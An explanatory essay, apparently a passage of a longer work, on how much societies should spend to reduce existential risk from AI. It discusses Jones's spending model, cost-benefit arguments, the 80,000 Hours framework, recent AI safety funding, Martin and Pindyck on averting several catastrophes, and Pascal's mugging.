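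The $10 billion leaves out the cost of any rules that would slow AI down. The economist Joshua Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically, and that this will not happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right about the method, most of what people would give up for safety is the benefits of AI.

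### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) looks at AI alone. Jones, a Stanford economist, begins with COVID-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones treats the comparison only as a rough benchmark, since there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount to give up for COVID-19.

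In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety. There is a single risk of extinction at the end of the period, and money spent on safety lowers it. The person cares only about their own life. They should keep moving money into safety until another dollar of safety is worth no more than the consumption it replaces, which gives the condition

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

where

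- s is the share of income that goes to safety;
- η is the elasticity of the risk, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%;
- δ is the risk of extinction;
- v is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

Jones values a life at $10 million and puts an American's yearly consumption at $56,000, so v is about 180. He uses a risk of 1% and an elasticity of 0.01, which means that 1% more spending would lower the risk from 1% to 0.9999%. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the best share is about 1.8% of income.

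The fuller model replaces the fixed elasticity with a curve on which each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk after ten years, half of which no amount of money could remove. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest, taking the risk from 1% to 0.75%, as Jones puts it in slides from August 2025. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Optimal spending falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if the model gives some weight to one future generation as large as the present population.

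Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with random ones. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could eliminate ranged from none to all, and the value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

The best spending is zero when even the first dollar buys less safety than it costs. In the model this happens, approximately, when

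ξ × T × W < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and W is what people would pay to eliminate all of the removable risk, in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If safety spending is a fifth as effective, the product falls to 0.6 and the recommended spending falls from 15.8% of GDP to zero. The recommendation is also zero if the initial risk is 0.1%. A third of the runs end at zero because the random inputs often include a small risk or ineffective spending. When Jones let the risk range up to 10%, only 13% of runs ended at zero.

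### A problem with the 15.8%

The baseline result does not fit Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $136,000 per American. It lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which at $10 million a life is worth about $33,000. Jones values removing the entire 1% risk at $100,000 a person, which is still less than the cost.

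The discrepancy appears to come from the units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption but treats each ten-year period as a single unit of income, so a decade of sacrifice counts as if it lasted one year. If both are in years, T drops out of the condition for zero spending. The baseline then gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is below 1, so the best spending is zero. The same correction would make zeros more common in the random runs and lower the 8.1% average. In the version published in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases.

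The simple example still works if the 1.8% is a share of one year's income rather than every year's. One year's GDP is about $31 trillion, so the total would be around $550 billion, not far from Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion. But the agreement means little, because the elasticity of 0.01 is a guess, and an elasticity of 0.001 would give $55 billion.

### How much safety the money buys

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of AI safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Gan studies a regulator that wants to limit both the monthly risk from AI and the delay to its development. In one scenario, the regulator can meet both limits only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed. The assumed productivity is fitted to the judgments of a forecasting group.

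Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions the 0.01 in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* and asks what the money would be spent on. During the pandemic it was clear what people were giving up and which deaths they were trying to avoid. Both are less clear with AI, and most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI develops. Lashkari puts all investment in AI at about 1% of US GDP. A safety budget of 15.8% would be many times that amount.

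Jones's ranges also leave out the possibility that safety spending does harm. In the online discussion *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (OOMs are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), a commenter noted that many people working to reduce AI risk accuse others in the field of increasing it. If some projects do raise the risk, a larger budget could be worse than a small one unless funders can identify those projects.

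Jones told Gilson (2026), a writer for Stanford's business school, that he could not give an exact figure but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". That weaker claim does not depend on the 15.8% figure. With the lives of 340 million Americans valued at $10 million each, $10 billion of safety work is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about one in 340,000. A person can know very little about how well the research works and still expect it to reduce the risk by that much.

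### What people pay to avoid extinction

Both calculations treat extinction as the sum of individual deaths, but people may not see it that way. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, Chevalier (2025) tests this using the example of asteroids, which could also destroy a city or the whole of civilisation.

NASA began serious work on deflecting asteroids in 2015, and in 2022 it changed the path of a harmless one. Chevalier estimates that the work cut the ten-year risk of an asteroid disaster fatal to the United States or a large part of it from 24 to 12 in a million. Across 340 million Americans, that saves about 4,000 lives in expectation. The work cost at most about $3 billion, or $0.75 million a life, which is a tenth of the $7.5 million a life that Jones's method implies for a danger ten years away.

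The low figure could mean that Americans care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths. But it could also mean that asteroid defence is a bargain, since a government that pays $0.75 million for something may have been willing to pay much more. Chevalier's method rules this out by assuming that further spending would have worked as well as the money already spent. Public opinion also points towards more spending. In a 2023 Pew survey, only 9% of American adults thought that NASA should not do this work, and 60% called it a top priority. Chevalier suggests that voters may find it hard to judge whether the government is spending enough on a very unlikely disaster.

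Countries also have a reason to leave the spending to others. A country whose people stay at home during a pandemic mostly protects itself, but one that prevents extinction protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing. Apart from the United States and Europe, hardly any country spends money on asteroid defence. With AI the incentives are worse, because a country that holds back its own industry may give its rivals a reason to speed up. Shulman and Thornley see this problem as an opportunity for cooperation. By their cautious figures, a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries could share the cost and each gain more than it paid.

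### Whether the argument from future lives goes too far

Shulman and Thornley prefer the argument from living people partly because they think the argument from future lives "overshoots": it would require sacrifices that voters would reject. Under cost-benefit analysis, citizens pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them, and American agencies have used it for major regulations since the 1980s.

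They add that longtermists would lose little by settling for it. Many of the best measures against extinction, such as AI safety research and pathogen detection, also save living people cheaply enough to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. The remaining measures cost more and achieve less, partly because the earlier ones have already removed some of the danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that an escape leads to an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of escape reduce the total risk by half a percentage point. If a detection network has already halved the chance that an escape leads to catastrophe, the same laboratories reduce the total risk by only a quarter of a point.

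Refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation are harder to justify this way, since they would save hardly anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund them with what citizens are willing to give for moral reasons. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists could try to persuade people to give more. In one survey they cite, the share of people who thought extinction uniquely bad, compared with a disaster that killed nearly everyone, rose from 23% to 50% when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences. But Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should not push governments, publicly or privately, to spend more than citizens are willing to pay.

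The claim that longtermists would lose little is hard to assess, because Shulman and Thornley do not estimate how much risk would remain. Even a small remaining risk would matter to a strong longtermist. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, each hundredth of a percentage point of risk means an expected loss of 10 billion lives.

Ord disputes the charge of overshooting. Someone can believe that all people matter equally whenever they live and still think there are limits to what a government may demand of the present generation. Most people who believe that foreigners matter as much as their neighbours do not conclude that the state should take nearly everything its citizens own and send it abroad. Some reasons to prevent extinction also don't involve counting future lives, such as a duty not to break a chain of some 10,000 generations. Ord's proposals are moderate. In *The Precipice* (2020) he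 suggested raising spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold, from less than a thousandth of 1% of world output, with 1% as a possible longer-term target.

Thornley and Shulman accept that some longtermist arguments do not call for too much spending. They answer that a government cannot use these arguments to decide when to stop spending, because the arguments include no figure for how much risk a billion dollars must remove to be well spent. Ord's reply shows that a longtermist can consistently favour a moderate budget. But the limit on that budget then comes from a view about what governments may ask of people, and anyone who accepts such a limit has given up the claim that reducing this risk outranks everything else.

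In practice the two sides favor spending similar shares of output. The $400 billion package would cost $40 billion a year, about 0.13% of American GDP, and a hundredfold increase from Ord's starting point would bring world spending to at most 0.1% of world output.

### Where the spending should stop

Cost-benefit analysis does provide a stopping point. The table shows how far different amounts of spending would have to lower the risk of extinction to be worth their cost to Americans, at $10 million a life and without discounting:

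| Spending over ten years | Cut in risk needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.0003 |
| $1 trillion ($100 billion a year) | 0.03 |
| $3.1 trillion (1% of GDP a year) | 0.09 |
| $25 trillion (8.1% of GDP a year) | 0.74 |
| $49 trillion (15.8% of GDP a year) | 1.4 |

If the risk is 1%, the last of these budgets could not be worthwhile even if it made AI perfectly safe. To be worthwhile, the $25 trillion would have to remove three-quarters of the risk, and spending 1% of GDP a year would have to remove about a tenth. Removing a tenth is possible, but nobody has shown that this spending would do it. Spending tens of billions of dollars a year is much easier to defend. That would still be a large increase, since Shulman and Thornley put world spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year.

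The same test applies to every other policy. A government that applies it should fund AI safety projects until the next one costs more than it is worth, and should do the same for road safety and clean air.

Donors would compare the package with malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000. Counting everyone in the world, a 0.1-point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people saves 5 million lives in expectation. The package costs $400 billion, which is $80,000 per life saved, or $16,000 if the cut is 0.5 points. The AI measures alone would match the nets' cost per life if their $10 billion lowered the risk by 0.05 percentage points, half the reduction Shulman and Thornley cautiously assume for the entire package.

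## Dividing resources between problems

Estimates of cost per life saved exist only for particular projects, such as malaria nets and the $400 billion package. A donor choosing between whole fields, such as AI safety, nuclear security and farm animal welfare, usually has much less information. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers, sets out a rougher method in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Coefficient Giving created the method, and 80,000 Hours developed it further with researchers at the University of Oxford. It requires three estimates for each field.

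### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The donor wants to know the marginal value of a dollar in each field. The framework breaks this into three ratios:

- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

80,000 Hours calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability". When the ratios are multiplied, "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once on the top and once on the bottom, so they cancel, leaving good done / extra dollar.

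Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people, so that solving 1% of the problem saves 1,000 lives. The world spends $50 million on it, and doctors think that 10% more money would solve another 1%, so tractability is 0.1. A 1% increase in resources costs $500,000 and solves 0.1% of the problem, which saves 100 lives at $5,000 each. If the world were already spending $500 million and the other two ratios were the same, a 1% increase would cost $5 million, or $50,000 per life saved.

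Problems can differ by factors of thousands, so 80,000 Hours uses a logarithmic scale on which a two-point difference represents a tenfold difference. A field that receives $100 million a year gets 6 points for neglectedness, and one that receives $1 billion gets 4. The scores for the three ratios can be added together.

The moral disagreements all go into the importance score. 80,000 Hours gives a 1% reduction in the risk of extinction the same score as saving a billion years of healthy life every year. It calls such comparisons extremely uncertain and says it takes a longtermist view when making them. Someone who gives less weight to future generations would score extinction lower and could still use the rest of the method.

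### How fast returns diminish

Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of spending achieves about as much as the one before. Going from $10 million to $20 million would do about as much good as going from $100 million to $200 million, so a dollar in the larger field would do about a tenth as much.

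This assumption determines how to divide a budget. Let s be the weight of a problem, which combines its importance and its tractability, and let x be the amount spent on it. The good done is s × log x, and the next dollar is worth s/x. A budget does the most good when the next dollar is worth the same on every problem, since otherwise moving a dollar from one problem to another would do more good. Spending on each problem should therefore be proportional to its weight. If one problem has a weight of 10 and nine others each have a weight of 1, the big problem gets 10/19 of the budget, or about 53%, and each of the others gets about 5%.

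Under constant returns, every dollar spent on the big problem does ten times as much good as a dollar spent elsewhere, however much it has already received, so it gets the whole budget. For the cases in between, suppose the next dollar is worth s divided by x to the power ρ, where a higher ρ means that returns diminish faster:

| ρ | Fall in the value of the next dollar when spending doubles | Big problem's share of the budget |
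|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 26% |
| 1 (logarithmic returns) | 50% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 99.99% |
| 0 (constant returns) | none | 100% |

A problem that is ten times as weighty as its rivals takes almost all the money only if returns barely diminish.

An enormous weight can have the same effect. Under logarithmic returns, a problem 1,000 times as weighty as each of nine others gets 99% of the budget, and the argument from future lives can easily produce a factor of 1,000. But returns to reducing a risk cannot stay logarithmic indefinitely, because a risk cannot fall below zero. Suppose each $1 billion removes a tenth of the remaining risk, so that each billion is worth 10% less than the one before. If two risks differ only in weight, and one is ten times as weighty, it should get about $22 billion more than the other. If it is a million times as weighty, it should get about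 $131 billion more, and the two should share any further money equally. A donor with $1 billion would still give all of it to the weightier risk, but a government with a budget of trillions would fund both. Jones's optimal spending on AI safety is far less than the whole economy for a similar reason.

### Doubts about the framework

People often use the framework informally by asking whether a problem is big, solvable and ignored, which can lead to double counting. Progress is usually harder in a crowded field, so someone who marks the field down for being intractable and again for being crowded counts the same fact twice. The ratios avoid this by defining tractability as progress per percentage increase in resources.

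Critics question the need to estimate the ratios separately, since their product is the good done per dollar. Estimating that directly is sometimes easier. Nobody needs to know how much the world spends on malaria to work out what nets cost per life saved. A direct estimate is harder for AI safety research, because few people could say what an extra $1,000 would achieve, though some might be able to guess how much of the problem twice as many researchers would solve. Mistakes are also easier to spot in three separate guesses than in a single overall figure.

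Tractability is the weakest of the three estimates. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which contributes to almost two-thirds of the world's ill health. Only a few institutes study its causes, but many scientists think it would be very hard to slow. In global health, past programmes show roughly what more money would do. In a field that needs new ideas, the estimate depends on expert judgement. If one expert thinks doubling AI safety work would remove 10% of the risk and another thinks 0.1%, their estimates of the good done per dollar differ by a factor of 100. The difference would be no larger if they disagreed about whether the field received $100 million or $10 billion a year.

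The results also depend on how broadly each problem is defined. Malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is one of the most promising parts of global health. A donor could even define helping one poor person as a separate problem. If nobody is helping that person, the problem is infinitely neglected, even though helping them does no more good than helping their neighbour.

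Problems also overlap. If someone used AI to design a pathogen, the resulting pandemic would be both an AI disaster and a biological one, and a network to detect new pathogens would reduce both risks. An analyst who credits the network's full benefit to each problem counts it twice. Analysts must also decide how to count work that reduces a risk but is done for other reasons. A company that makes solar panels for profit helps to limit climate change, and an AI company that makes its products more reliable may make them safer. 80,000 Hours counts only the money and people deliberately aimed at a problem, and lowers the tractability score where others are already doing much of the work indirectly.

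*Against neglectedness*, an online essay, argues that the framework gives neglectedness too much weight. A field can be small because nothing in it works. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only when others have ignored a problem for bad reasons, such as not caring about the people it affects. It thinks this is common, and that the neglect of future generations is the clearest case.

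80,000 Hours does not take its scores literally. Some of them imply that work on one problem does 10,000 times as much good as work on another, and it doesn't believe the real differences are that large. It is reasonably confident in a ranking when the gap is at least four points, which represents a factor of 100, and treats a gap of three or less as a close call. The framework can therefore identify a group of promising fields, but it is much too imprecise to show that one of them should receive all the resources.

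### How neglected AI risk still is

Shulman and Thornley's figure for world spending on AI risk, less than $100 million a year, is now badly out of date. Four large donors gave about $490 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.7 billion in 2026:

| Donor | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
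| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |

These totals may include some money twice, when one donor gives through another. They also leave out what governments and AI companies themselves spend on safety.

If the importance and tractability of AI safety had stayed the same, the rise in funding from $100 million to $1.7 billion would mean that an extra dollar now does about a seventeenth as much good as before. They have probably changed, though. For instance, researchers can now study much more capable systems than a few years ago, which may have made the problem more tractable. But anyone who argues for AI safety because almost nobody funds it is relying on old figures.

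The number of people working on AI safety has grown more slowly than funding. About 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The count misses many researchers at universities and in China whose employers do not describe themselves as AI safety organisations, and it includes some people at broader institutes who mostly work on other subjects. Technical staff have been growing by about 21% a year, while the four donors expected to more than triple their grants in a single year. If the field lacks skilled people more than money, an extra researcher may now be worth much more to it than a donation that would cover their salary. The supply of people may grow, since training fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026.

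How neglected AI safety looks depends on what it is compared with. Global health received about $300 billion a year when 80,000 Hours compiled its figures in the late 2010s, nearly 180 times the $1.7 billion that the four donors expected to spend on AI safety in 2026. Efforts against factory farming received less than $100 million, so AI safety is no longer the more neglected of the two unless spending on farm animals has grown just as fast. President Biden's plan for pandemic defences would have cost about ten times as much per year as the donors expected to spend in 2026, whereas the donors could spend more within two years than NASA ever has on deflecting asteroids. By Lashkari's estimate of total investment in AI, the donors' $1.7 billion is about half a cent for every dollar spent on building the technology.

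Coefficient Giving, the largest of these donors, also funds global health. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, announced that Coefficient had set aside $175 million for its recommendations in 2026. The charitable funding platform Manifund, in its directory of AI safety donors, mentions an August 2026 grant from Coefficient to the Against Malaria Foundation, which describes the grant as the largest it has ever received from Coefficient.

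Much more charitable money may become available. TNW, a technology news site, reported an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and the founders and employees of Anthropic hold about $370 billion in charitable assets. If they gave away 10% of that each year, the annual total would be $37 billion, more than five times what Coefficient has directed since 2014. According to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* (2026), Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity.

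Only part of this would go to AI safety, but even a tenth would more than triple the 2026 total, and the field could stop being neglected within a few years. However, most of this wealth is in shares of AI companies, so a fall in their value would shrink the safety budget. TNW also points out that independent scrutiny of these companies is coming to depend on their value.

### An organisation that chose one problem

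From 2016, 80,000 Hours ranked AI as the most pressing problem but still advised people on many others. On 20 March 2025, Bowerman (2025) announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that the organisation would concentrate on AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, 80,000 Hours explains the change by saying that companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It sees a chance to influence the technology before laws and norms are settled, and believes it can help more people do so. It adds that people have done fairly little so far to reduce the risks.

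The three ratios capture only part of this argument. Neglectedness covers the small amount of existing work, but none of the ratios covers the window of opportunity. A problem that will be much harder to influence in five years can deserve money before an equally important one that can wait.

The change has drawbacks. 80,000 Hours said it would do little or no research into careers outside AI and would raise its bar for new material on other subjects. Its existing articles would stay online, and its job board would still list some jobs in other fields. It acknowledged that those fields would become more neglected, and suggested that somebody else might set up a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security. It also described the decision as a bet that might not pay off. If AI progress stalled, the organisation could lose some of the trust it had built by covering many causes. A narrower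 focus might also put off some of its usual readers, including people who would otherwise have worked on AI.

A single organisation can have good reasons to concentrate even if returns to the field as a whole diminish. 80,000 Hours said that it did not have enough staff to cover AI safety well, let alone everything else. A team that knows one subject thoroughly may do more good than the same team spread over six, and 80,000 Hours accepts in its framework that increasing returns are more likely within an organisation than across a field. It also recommends that a large group of people working together spread out over several problems. Even after the change, 80,000 Hours did not think that everyone who wants to do as much good as possible should work on AI.

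### Averting several catastrophes

So far, we have assumed that the value of addressing each problem doesn't depend on what happens to the others. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that this assumption can fail when the catastrophes are large. They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by society's willingness to pay, the largest share of its consumption that it would give up forever to eliminate the danger. The cost is the permanent consumption tax needed to fund the policy. If there were only one potential catastrophe, society should avert it whenever willingness to pay exceeds the cost.

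A simple case shows how this rule can fail. Suppose two catastrophes are certain to happen at some future date, and each will halve consumption. Society has a risk aversion of 2, which means that a dollar is worth four times as much to people when they are half as rich. If only one catastrophe were coming, society would pay up to 33% of its consumption to avert it. With both coming, it would pay up to 40% to avert either one, because people expect to be poorer and so value what they would save more. But it would pay only 60% to avert both. If averting each one costs 35%, both policies pass the usual test, since 40% is more than 35%. But once society has averted one catastrophe, averting the other is worth only 33%, which is less than it costs, so society should avert only one.

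For the general rule, let w be willingness to pay, τ the cost and η the degree of risk aversion. Martin and Pindyck convert w and τ into utility:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

Society should then choose the set of catastrophes that gives the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s)

or 1 if it averts none. Benefits add while costs multiply.

Suppose risk aversion is 2 and society faces two catastrophes, A and B. Averting A would cost 20% of consumption, and society would pay up to 50%. Averting B would cost 8%, and society would pay up to 10%. The formulas give averting A a benefit of 1/0.5 − 1 = 1 and a cost of 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25. They give averting B a benefit of 1/0.9 − 1 = 0.111 and a cost of 1/0.92 − 1 = 0.087.

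| Policy | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | | 1.00 |
| Avert B only | 1.111 / 1.087 | 1.02 |
| Avert both | 2.111 / (1.25 × 1.087) | 1.55 |
| Avert A only | 2 / 1.25 | 1.60 |

With a risk aversion of 2, these values mean that averting A alone is as good as a permanent 60% rise in consumption, even after subtracting the cost. Averting B as well reduces the net gain to 55%. B is worth averting on its own, but not once society has decided to avert A.

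A shortcut gives the same result. If society is going to avert A, averting B is worthwhile only if B's benefit divided by its cost is greater than 1 plus A's benefit. Here that ratio is 0.111/0.087, or 1.28, which is below the threshold of 2. A society that has averted A would give up at most 5.3% of its remaining consumption to avert B, but averting B costs 8%.

The threshold is higher because A made the future look bleak, and B's 10% was measured while that danger was still there. Martin and Pindyck instead explain it by saying that people who have already given up a lot find a further sacrifice more painful. But A's cost does not appear in the threshold, and B would fail to meet it even if averting A were free. A's cost would matter too if B had a fixed price. If B always cost 8% of the original consumption, it would take 10% of what remained after society had paid for A.

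Even small policies can interfere with each other if there are enough of them. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2014), the working paper that preceded the article, considers many identical catastrophes, each worth averting on its own. Averting all of them would cut consumption almost to zero. In the published version, if averting each one brings a benefit worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should avert about 17 of them at a risk aversion of 2 and only 6 at a risk aversion of 4. At a risk aversion of 1, the policies no longer interfere with each other, and society should adopt every policy whose benefit exceeds its cost.

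### Seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven dangers, which do not include AI:

| Catastrophe | Average gap between events | Expected loss of consumption | Cost of averting | Willingness to pay, risk aversion 2 | Willingness to pay, risk aversion 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 50 years | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| Climate | 250 years | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% |
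| Nuclear terrorism | 25 years | 6% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% |
| Bioterrorism | 25 years | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Floods | 6 years | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Storms | 7 years | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| Earthquakes | 33 years | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |

Each of the seven policies is worth more than it costs when considered alone. But with a risk aversion of 2, society should avert only five of the catastrophes, leaving out climate and earthquakes. With a risk aversion of 4, it should avert the mega-virus, the climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism and floods. Greater risk aversion raises the priority of the climate catastrophe most because it is rare but severe, and more risk-averse people care more about the worst outcomes.

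Martin and Pindyck stress that the numbers are rough. The figures for floods, storms and earthquakes are based on a fair amount of data, but those for terrorism come from a few writers' subjective estimates. Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* explains how they got the figures for the mega-virus. They started from the influenza pandemic of 1918–19, which killed 3–5% of the world's population, and assumed that the next one would kill 3.5%. They treated this as equivalent to a 17.5% fall in consumption, based on what people pay to avoid a risk of death. The cost of 2% of world output was a best guess.

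### What this means for a costly AI policy

For most current proposals on AI, the interaction hardly matters. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about 0.13% of American GDP a year, and a few policies of that size have almost no effect on each other's value. The interaction becomes important for a policy that costs several per cent of consumption or more. A long halt to advanced AI could cost that much if the technology would otherwise have made people much richer.

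Ranking the risks and starting at the top can be a serious mistake with policies of this size. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, averting the first of three catastrophes is worth 50% of consumption and costs a third of it. Averting either of the others is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. Suppose the first is an AI disaster and the policy that averts it is a halt. If society could afford only one policy, it should choose the halt, which has a value of 1.33, compared with 1.28 for either of the others. Adopting all three policies would raise the value to 1.37, but averting only the other two catastrophes would raise it to 1.41, the highest of any option. A risk that should come first when society can address only one may therefore deserve no resources when it can address several.

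Under the model, if risk aversion is high enough, society should avert only the catastrophe with the highest value of (1 − τ)/(1 − w). At lower levels of risk aversion, the choice can change several times. Martin and Pindyck drew random costs and benefits for eight catastrophes, one of which they called "doomsday". With a risk aversion of 5, society should avert only doomsday. At 4 it should avert two of the others, and at 3 it should avert three catastrophes other than doomsday. At lower levels doomsday is worth averting again. Economists often use values between 2 and 5, so a government could accept every estimate of cost and benefit and still not know whether to avert doomsday.

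The model does not fit human extinction well. In it, people survive each catastrophe but are poorer afterwards, which is why one danger makes it more valuable to remove another. Martin and Pindyck count the death of a given share of the population as a loss of at least five times that share of consumption. A disaster that killed a fifth of humanity would therefore count as the loss of all consumption, so the conversion cannot handle anything worse. With extinction, by contrast, preventing one cause is worth less if another is likely to end humanity soon afterwards, as Thorstad's correction for background risk shows. Making AI much less likely to cause extinction would thus make it more valuable to prevent engineered pandemics.

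The form a policy's cost takes also matters. Martin and Pindyck assume that each policy takes a fixed share of consumption forever. They note that if costs and benefits were both changes in the growth rate, society should follow the usual rule and carry out every policy whose benefit exceeds its cost. They consider this a less reasonable model of most policies. But the main cost of slowing AI might well be slower growth, and in that case slowing it would not be a reason to give up other policies that pass the usual test.

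## Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

Comparing options by expected value can favour one that is very unlikely to succeed. Malaria nets save 250,000 lives for $1 billion. If 10²⁴ people could live in the future, spending the same money on preventing extinction saves more lives in expectation if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 4 × 10¹⁸. A donor who chose to prevent extinction at those odds would let 250,000 people die, almost certainly without saving anyone else. Critics compare this choice to handing your wallet to an unarmed mugger because he tells a good story.

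### Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that even a small chance of eternity in heaven outweighs anything a believer could give up on Earth. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) replaces the infinite reward with a finite threat. A stranger threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is given five dollars. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger.

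*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the problem into a dialogue. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to repay Pascal many times the wallet's value tomorrow if Pascal hands it over tonight. Pascal refuses, because the more money the mugger promises, the less likely he is to have it. The mugger then claims magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, who values every extra day equally. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days. The expected gain is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

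Pascal's mistake is hard to identify, because he doesn't trust the mugger and his arithmetic is correct. But once he names a probability, the mugger can promise a payoff large enough to outweigh it without offering any more evidence, and anyone else could take his money in the same way.

Pascal could protect himself by lowering the probability in proportion to the size of the promise, roughly as he did with the money. Yudkowsky saw no good reason why a careful reasoner would always do this. Some formal versions of Occam's razor make a hypothesis less probable the longer the computer program needed to describe it. Nobody could write out 3↑↑↑3 in full, but a short program can compute it, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worried that if an AI reasoned this way, absurd scenarios might come to control everything it did.

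Another defence is that some hidden being might be equally likely to reward Pascal for refusing. This works only if the two possibilities cancel exactly. If paying makes the reward even slightly more likely than refusing does, a large enough reward still gives paying the higher expected value.

### Whether AI risk is such a case

*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, an online essay from 2015, objects that people had begun to call any argument with a low probability and huge stakes a Pascal's mugging. People often apply this label to concern about AI. Many reply that it cannot be a mugging because the probability of an AI catastrophe is high, which confuses that probability with the chance of doing something about it.

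Suppose an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting Earth, and a stranger in an alley offers to deflect it by magic in return for your wallet. The risk is grave, but the offer is still a mugging, because handing over the wallet will almost certainly make no difference. The case for an action depends on the probability that it changes the outcome. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 20% therefore still has to show that a particular donation, career or law has a reasonable chance of averting the catastrophe.

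There is little evidence about an individual's chance of making a difference. One argument is that almost anyone is within about four introductions of a president or the head of an AI company, and can indirectly influence someone who matters. This suggests that an individual's chance is much better than the mugger's, but it doesn't quantify that chance.

Governments are in a stronger position because they can fund research, regulate companies and negotiate with each other. If the risk is high, they probably have some way to lower it. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumption, the $400 billion package they propose would have a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe.

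Small contributions also add up. About 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in 2025. If together they lower the risk by one percentage point, each lowers it by about one in 110,000 on average. If they all decided that was too small to bother with, the risk would stay one percentage point higher.

Payments to the mugger don't add up like this. If he has no magic powers, a million payments achieve no more than one. AI safety work is somewhere in between. Different projects can each remove part of the risk, but they may all fail if nobody can solve the problem in time. The important probability is therefore the chance that the whole effort helps. Someone who put that chance at one in a trillion would have reason to worry that the case for the work resembled the mugger's offer, however many researchers joined in.

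The argument from future lives can also produce Pascal's muggings that don't rely on magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a man in a pub tries to get a free pint from a descendant of Pascal by appealing to plausible facts about the long-term future and to the tiny chance that everyday actions affect it.

### How small is too small

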